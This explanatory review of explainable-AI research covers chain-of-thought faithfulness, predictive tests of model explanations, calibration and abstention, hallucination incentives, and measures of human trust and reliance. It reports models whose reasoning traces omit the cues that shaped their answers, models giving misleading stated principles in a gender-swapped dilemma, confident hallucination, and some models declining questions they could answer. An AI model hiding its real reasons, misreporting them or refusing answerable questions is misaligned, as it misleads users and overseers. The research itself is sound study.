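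The hints in these tests are also unusually plain. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models. In all of them, the chain of thought less often recorded a decision to suit the user's preferences when the model had to infer those preferences, for example from emails, than when the prompt stated them.

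An explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones, since no short text can describe everything that happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint tests passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, so the written steps can be real causes of the answer even when they omit the hint.

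This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fabrication, but it would not help the refused applicant much. A trace that covers her debts but not her postcode omits what she would most want to know. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for both points in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who presents a trace as an explanation to verify it and report how faithful it is.

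### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Hint tests are also wearing out, because newer models fall for hints less often and so provide fewer changed answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families as follows:

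1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. Five LLMs predict the model's answer to the similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The model answers the similar case, which shows whose predictions were right.

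The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Using real cases avoided the odd or medically inconsistent ones that automatic editing can produce.

Their measure is the normalised version of the simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

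*A* is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. A rise from 80% to 86%, as in the earlier loan officer example, gives a gain of 0.3, or 30%. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, and a negative value means the explanation made predictions worse.

All 18 models had gains, ranging from 11% to 37%. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as the explanations written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Gains varied greatly by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

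Some of the remaining errors are not due to the explanations, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so the explanations still left out much that was predictable.

Some explanations were misleading, not just incomplete. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

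In one of these cases, a traffic dilemma, four men would die if GPT-5.2 did nothing and four women would die if it swerved. It chose to do nothing, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that doing nothing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. The principle it had stated requires the same choice both times, so gender probably influenced at least one of the decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

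Mayne and colleagues think misleading explanations arise mostly because models have trouble describing how they use relevant facts. Hidden social bias does not seem to be the usual cause. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when race, sex or age did.

Any sensible explanation could also improve prediction, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that outside models lack.

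The advantage is real but small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Outside explanations, written without access to the model that made the decision, produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reasons any capable model could work out from the question and the answer. These may well be the true reasons, since LLMs could decide such cases in similar ways, but the test cannot confirm this because a false explanation can also predict a model's decisions well, as Rudin's re-arrest example showed. Mayne and colleagues' predictors were also LLMs, whereas the human volunteers in Hong and Roth's study gained far less from GPT-4's explanations.

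### Whether accuracy reaches the user

Developers who try to make explanations more accurate usually assume that this will help users understand the system better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw a jagged curve and had to predict whether an AI would label it A or B. The simulated AI chose A if one particular stretch of the curve contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured heatmap, to find the right stretch. The heatmap showed only where to look, so it didn't give away the answer.

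Each participant saw heatmaps of one accuracy level, with the highlighted stretch overlapping the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
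| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted clearly worse with heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct ones, and at those levels they did little better than guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points from the less accurate heatmaps.

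Individual scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Even people who predicted well hadn't always grasped the rule. Of the 23 who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different pattern and two reported no pattern.

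Participants were also poor judges of whether the heatmaps had helped them. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance. Ratings tracked performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then mainly among those who predicted well.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the inaccurate ones were useless or misled people. The curves were also deliberately abstract, so participants had no knowledge to fall back on, whereas a doctor might notice that a heatmap on a scan was highlighting the wrong organ. Within those limits, the experiment gives developers reason not to assume that users will notice an improvement from 85% to 100%, and to test even a perfectly accurate explanation on the people who will use it.

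### How people compare

Phillips and colleagues found that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable too, so it would be unfair to judge these results against a standard of perfect accuracy. Psychologists use the term "introspection illusion" for the mistaken belief that people can learn the causes of their decisions by looking inward. Evidence suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. Most people do not realise how unreliable their explanations are.

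People can also make accurate decisions without being able to explain them accurately, because much of the work becomes automatic and harder to describe as they gain expertise. Having to explain can even make their judgment worse. People are usually poor at detecting lies when they have to say outright whether someone is lying, but they do better when their judgment is measured indirectly.

An experienced loan officer could therefore refuse the applicant, sincerely say that her debts were the reason, and be wrong. None of this research measures people on the scale that Mayne and colleagues used for LLMs, so we can't tell from it whether the officer's or a model's account of a refusal would be more accurate. But the bank can test a model by changing the postcode in her file, running it again and comparing the two results, which wouldn't work with the officer because he would remember the file.

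## Saying when the system does not know

The Knowledge Limits principle covers two situations, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a bird classifier. In the first, the classifier is given a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain. In the second, it is given a picture of a bird, which is inside its domain but too blurred for it to choose a species with confidence.

A bank's lending model can reach the limits of its knowledge in two ways. If it learned only from personal borrowers and somebody submits a company's accounts, the case is outside what it was trained on. The model can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of applicant. If half of the past borrowers with records like hers defaulted, it can't reliably predict whether she will.

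### Detecting the apple and the blurred bird

Low confidence is the easier problem to detect. A classifier usually gives each species a probability, and its developers can set a threshold, say 80%, below which it names no species. For the blurred bird it might give 45% to a sparrow and 40% to a finch, so it would name neither.

The same check can miss the apple. If the classifier has only bird species to choose from, its probabilities must add up to 100% across those species, so it could give a round red apple a 95% probability of being a robin. That figure means that a robin fits much better than any other bird, not that the picture probably shows a bird. Developers therefore need a separate check, such as adding a "no bird" category or measuring how far a picture lies from the training examples and rejecting those that are too far. For loan files, simple rules about which figures must be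 present, and in what range, will catch many unsuitable cases. None of these checks catches everything, and a classifier that learned its "no bird" category from fruit and furniture may still label a bat as a bird.

The system should also tell users different things in these cases. It should tell someone with a blurred photograph of a bird that a sharper one might help. It should tell someone with a photograph of an apple that it found no bird, or she may keep retaking the photograph. The bank should send the company to its business lending department. It should send the applicant the model is uncertain about to a loan officer, who can ask about savings that the model has no record of.

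### Calibration

An 80% threshold is useful only if the system's confidence figures are roughly right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a system gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 are right, its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Suppose it also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and gets 195 right, or 65%. Here it is underconfident by 5 points. The *expected calibration error* averages such gaps, ignoring their direction and weighting each by its number of answers:

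$$\frac{200}{500}\times 15+\frac{300}{500}\times 5=9\text{ points}$$

A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping users tell which answers to doubt. For example, it could be right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence in every answer. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They often use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 would be chance).

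### What declining to answer buys

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, an error rate of 20%. Its developers then set a threshold so that it answers only the 700 questions on which it is most confident and refers the other 300 to a person. It gets 665 of the 700 right, which cuts the error rate on the questions it answers to 5%.

The system would have got 135 of those 300 right and 165 wrong. If it had declined 300 questions at random, its error rate would have stayed at about 20%, so the whole gain comes from discrimination. Overall accuracy rises only if the person who takes the declined questions gets more than 135 right, and they may be hard for him too.

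People using the system may also need to recognise their own limits. Phillips and colleagues found that people, experts included, are generally poor at estimating their own ability. Their confidence in a particular decision is a better guide, and predicts better than chance whether that decision is right.

### Why language models guess

In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating knowledge limits, so they left the principle out of their review of evaluation methods. Researchers have since studied it extensively in LLMs, where the line between questions outside the system's scope and questions it can't answer confidently is less clear. An LLM accepts any text, and a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's.

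In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper, written mostly by OpenAI employees, traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. They prove that, roughly,

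$$\text{share of errors produced}\;\ge\;2\times\text{share of statements sorted wrongly}$$

when the sorting uses the model's own probabilities, there are far more plausible false statements than true ones, and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot sort the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

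Some researchers think hallucinations are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid them on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never make things up, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

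Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers try to do well on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Human feedback can also discourage such admissions. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

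A system can therefore be highly accurate and still fail to say when it does not know. The website Live in the Future reports April 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The model's accuracy was 57%, the highest recorded on the test up to then. But its hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten, meaning that when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

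### Telling a model when to decline

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test question and penalising wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

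Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with stated confidence thresholds in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, uses 4,326 short factual questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

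In November 2026 Moon tested whether smaller models follow the threshold, using twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold. When they had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so they must have declined many questions they could have answered correctly.

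Even telling the models how likely an answer was to be right made little difference. Moon showed them a candidate answer with its probability and a threshold, and asked them whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Ordinary software can instead decide whether to release an answer. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and released only answers above a threshold. At a 50% threshold, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%. Calibration that holds for familiar questions can fail on unfamiliar ones, so a confidence threshold cannot replace a check for inputs the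 system was not designed to handle.

The same caution applies to methods with mathematical guarantees. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives bounds on how often a model answers and how often those answers are right. Conformal methods set their thresholds using sample questions, and their guarantees normally depend on later questions resembling the sample.

Moon's results also show why frequently declining to answer is poor evidence that a model recognises its limits. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) combines three measures: how often a model declines or hedges when it should, how often it avoids stating falsehoods without qualification, and how well calibrated its substantive answers are. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback declined questions they could answer and confidently answered questions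 that had no answer.

### What people do with a confidence score

Even an accurate measure of a system's confidence does not help if people ignore it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version of the task, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and chose which to keep. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a figure the researchers had checked for calibration.

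When participants could see the AI's confidence score, they switched to its prediction much more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The score had a similar effect in another version, where participants decided whether to delegate a case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Their final decisions were no more accurate, though. The AI was right on 75% of cases and participants on 65%, and people also found the AI's low-confidence cases hard. When a low score led them to distrust the AI's prediction, they had no better one to use instead. A bank that refers 300 uncertain files to a loan officer faces the same problem unless the officer has information or skills that the model lacks.

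Zhang and colleagues then replaced the score with a chart of Shapley values. They reasoned that no feature would stand out on an uncertain case, which might alert people to be careful. The chart had no visible effect on when people switched, and accuracy didn't improve. Only nine people saw it, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also didn't improve people's accuracy, though they raised their confidence.

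### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether such phrases help people answer correctly. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, which participants could research online. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt.

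| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person engages readers more. Participants who saw it were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limits.

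Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. When the AI expressed no doubt, people answered 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. When it did express doubt, people made up only part of that difference. The people without AI still scored highest overall, though this AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

Kim and colleagues assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong. The improvement therefore shows that expressing doubt made people more careful in general, not that people learned when to be careful. This carefulness had a drawback for the developer, because people who saw the first-person wording were less willing to use the system.

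Numerical uncertainty scores have not had this benefit for LLM users. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar questions with uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step or for each word, and none of the displays made them more accurate. This may be because LLMs' confidence scores are often too high, even for wrong answers.

### The gap between the model and its readers

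Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o assigned to their own answers. Across their experiments, they then showed 301 people the answers with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

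The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the explanations did so less well, with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging which were correct. They compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with short ones and with bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The AUC, which measures how well people's confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could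 be due to chance. A chatbot that adds three sentences of reasons to a guess may therefore make the guess more persuasive without making it easier to check.

Matching the words to the model's confidence helped. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which a phrase such as "I am not sure" happened to accompany an answer with low model confidence, and likewise for medium and high confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation on existing data, and the models are now old, but it tests whether people can use doubt that carries information. Kim and colleagues could not test this because the doubt in their study was random.

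### Safe operation or explanation

Knowledge Limits arguably doesn't belong in a list of principles about explanation. The other three concern the reasons a system gives, but this one, as worded, restricts when the system may operate. A classifier that shut down when shown an apple, without notifying the user, would comply. Phillips and colleagues themselves justify the principle partly as a safety measure to prevent "misleading, dangerous, or unjust outputs".

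In their fuller description, they go beyond the principle's wording and expect a system to identify and declare its limits. They count the reply that it found no bird as both an answer and an explanation. They also note that the other principles assume a system is working within its limits. Outside those limits, a classifier could truthfully and clearly explain that it labelled the apple a robin because it was round and red. That explanation would satisfy the other three principles, but the answer would be worthless to the user.

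Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a practical reason to keep the principle in the list, because the confidence score, unlike the Shapley chart, helped people decide when to follow the AI. The objection does show that the principle's wording is incomplete. It should require the system to tell the user which limit it has reached. An applicant who hears only that the bank "cannot assess" her file doesn't know whether to send a missing document, ask for a loan officer or try another lender.

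## What appropriate trust is and how it is measured

Accurate confidence scores help little if the people who see them trust the system too much or too little. Researchers studied this problem with other kinds of automation well before modern AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A loan officer who uses a lending model is in such a situation because she can't know in advance who will repay, and she is accountable for the bad loans.

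An officer who could check and understand everything the model did would hardly need to trust it. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, for them to understand it completely. Understanding the model better can reduce how much the officer has to take on trust, but with a large model she will still have to take much on trust.

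Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Many researchers call this calibrated trust, where "calibrated" describes a person's attitude rather than a model's confidence scores. When trust doesn't match the system's performance, people may *misuse* the system by relying on it in ways that break the assumptions it depends on, or *disuse* it by rejecting help it could have given. For example, a loan officer misuses a model built for personal borrowers if she uses it to assess a company's accounts, and disuses it if she ignores it after one mistake even though it is right more often than she is.

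### When trust, reliance and trustworthiness come apart

Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Any of them can be present without the others:

| Situation | Does she trust the model? | Does she follow it? | Is it trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the model, but overruling it means writing a report and she has no time. | No | Yes | Perhaps |
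| The model recommends a loan, but the applicant has just told her that he lost his job. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model is often wrong, but its screens look professional. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model is better than she is, but she remembers last year's mistake. | No | No | Yes |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that trust generally increases reliance, but that reliance also depends on other attitudes, such as self-confidence and perceived risk. A bank therefore can't infer that officers trust the model just because its records show they follow it, or that they make good decisions just because they report high trust in a survey.

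### Trust with the right cause

An officer's trust may match the model's quality only by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a company with a large budget builds both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface won't be disappointed, but her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust a much worse model just as much if it had the same interface. *Appropriate* trust is therefore a weaker condition. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust can be expected to be mostly appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

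In Phillips and colleagues' story of the father with cancer, the father's trust in his treatment was warranted only if he would have trusted a worse treatment less. By the same test, an explanation of an AI system fails if it would raise trust by the same amount whether the model was good or bad, even if the model is in fact good.

Jacovi and colleagues propose checking this in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
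2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by damaging it or by correcting its predictions.
3. Measure their trust again.

Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system's quality. A bank could test this by giving its officers a version of the model that is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, and seeing whether their ratings fall. The officers would need a fair chance to notice the difference, which they might not have if they never learn which borrowers repaid. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, people did not rate a classifier as less predictable when its outputs became more random.

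An explanation can produce warranted trust if the user understands how the model actually reasons and finds that this matches her own idea of good reasoning. Understanding alone is not enough, since a lay person can follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease and still not know whether it makes medical sense. Warranted trust can also come from evidence about results, such as a good record on realistic test cases, which requires no explanation.

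A successful explanation may therefore reduce trust. If it shows an officer that the model marks people down for their postcodes, she has good reason to rely on the model less. Jacovi and colleagues regard such distrust as desirable because it lets people use a system despite its flaws.

They also insist on specifying what people trust a system to do, which they call a *contract*. A loan officer might trust the model to predict defaults but not to treat ethnic groups equally. Trust in its accuracy can also be selective. Suppose half of all applicants are employees and half are self-employed, and the model is correct for half of applicants overall. If an explanation reveals that it is correct for 90% of employees and 10% of self-employed people, the officer can sensibly trust it for employees. The model is no more accurate than before, but she now knows where to expect its errors.

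### What trust questionnaires measure

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. Three of the statements were that the AI was trustworthy, that the participant could trust it, and that it was a source of dependable help. The other was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

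People answered the four statements consistently, which suggests that the statements measure a single attitude. It is less clear what that attitude is about. A lending model has no intentions, so someone who agrees with the statement about her best interests may be thinking of the bank or the developer. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people and leave it out of their account of trust in AI. They also argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake doesn't measure trust.

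A rating also can't show by itself whether trust is appropriate. If an officer rates their trust in a model at 5 out of 7 and the model is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether 5 is too high, because the scale has no fixed relation to accuracy. Researchers can only check whether ratings rise and fall with the model's performance.

People's ratings of how willing they are to rely on an AI system predict their behaviour only moderately well. Sun compared these ratings with how often people followed the system's advice and found a correlation of 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation with how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions was weaker, at 0.26. People who used the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, perhaps because those who doubt a system are more likely to check its sources.

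### Agreement and switching

Researchers who want to measure reliance directly usually ask participants to make each decision twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applicants' creditworthiness before and after seeing a model's prediction and explanations of it.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simple measures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. But reliance is often a matter of degree, as Lee and See observed. For decisions about quantities, such as the price of a flat, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first guess towards the AI's figure. Someone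 who first guesses £300,000, is advised £400,000 and settles on £350,000 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. For example, a bank could raise its officers' agreement and switch fractions to 100% by forbidding them to overrule the model.

### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose loan officers make 100 decisions to lend or refuse, first alone and then with a model's advice. The model is right on 80, and the officers alone are right on 60. In one trial they see only the advice, and in another they also see explanations. They never change their minds when the model agrees with them.

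| First decision and advice | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 77 |

The explanations seem to have helped, since the officers got five more decisions right. To see how, Schemmer and colleagues would set aside the 60 cases in which officer and model agreed from the start. An officer who sticks to a decision that the model shares may be relying on the model, on herself or on both, and nobody can tell which. They describe the remaining cases with two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

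$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions that met wrong advice}}$$

Without explanations, RAIR is 15/30, or 0.5, and RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. With explanations, RAIR rises to 0.8 and RSR falls to 0.3. The officers accepted more good advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct decisions.

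An officer who couldn't judge the advice at all and followed the model in a random half of her disagreements with it would average 0.5 on both RAIR and RSR. If she followed it in a random 80%, she would average 0.8 on RAIR and 0.2 on RSR. The two measures add up to 1 on average for anyone who chooses at random, so a higher total indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad. The officers' total was 1.2 without explanations and 1.1 with them. They got five more decisions right with explanations because they followed the model more often, which helps when it is right in 30 of 40 disagreements.

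Real explanations can have similar effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based ones and a lower RSR than no explanation.

In both trials the officers made fewer right decisions than the 80 they would have made by always following the model. Following it in exactly the right cases would have given them 90. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so neither 72 nor 77 would qualify. They acknowledge that perfect scores on both measures are unlikely in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

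### Competing definitions of over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers agree on this much, but they count the cases differently. The officers' over-reliance could be any of these figures:

| Way of counting | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 13 of 20 (65%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
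| Right first decisions given up for wrong advice, out of all that met wrong advice | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Right first decisions given up for wrong advice, out of all disagreements | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

All three show an increase, but a reader who compared 65% from one study with 7.5% from another might think the participants had behaved very differently. The 65% includes ten cases in which the officer was already wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a mistake that an AI led someone to make and one the person would have made anyway.

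Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They found three competing views:

- The *traditional* view, in 10 studies, counts whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they thought at first.
- The *appropriateness* view, also in 10, uses RAIR and RSR.
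- The *dominance* view, in the other two, asks whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or detrimental. It covers all eight combinations of right and wrong first decisions, advice and final decisions, including those where both agreed.

The studies also used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. If a study reports only over-reliance, an intervention can look successful when it has just made people more suspicious of all advice. In the loan example, officers who ignored the model completely would have a perfect RSR of 1 but get only 60 decisions right.

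Raees and Papangelis also question how far the results apply to real workplaces. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, and almost half set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. An experienced loan officer might recognise bad advice that a novice would accept, but might also be more reluctant to accept good advice.

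### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory diagnoses. For example, the officers with explanations got 77 decisions right but would have got 80 right by always following the model's advice, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet in 17 of their 23 errors they had accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

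Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. They then calculate the best result possible at that level.

Without explanations, the officers followed the model in 18 of the 40 disagreements. If they had chosen perfectly, all 18 would have been cases where only the model was right, and they would have kept all ten of their own correct decisions. Together with the 50 cases where both were right, that would have made 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they followed the model in 31 disagreements. The best choice would have included all 30 cases where only the model was right and one where it was wrong, leaving nine of their own correct decisions and a total of 89.

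| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 90 | 90 |
| Best possible at the officers' level of reliance | 78 | 89 |
| Actual result | 72 | 77 |
| Lost by following too often or too seldom | 12 | 1 |
| Lost by following in the wrong cases | 6 | 12 |

Guo and colleagues call the two losses *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide each by the most that combining person and AI could add to the better of the two alone:

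$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

*R* is the best possible result, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the best possible result at the person's level of reliance, *B* is the actual result, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the better of the results that the person and the AI get alone. Here *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub> is 90 − 80, or 10. Reliance loss therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.1 when the officers see explanations, while discrimination loss rises from 0.6 to 1.2.

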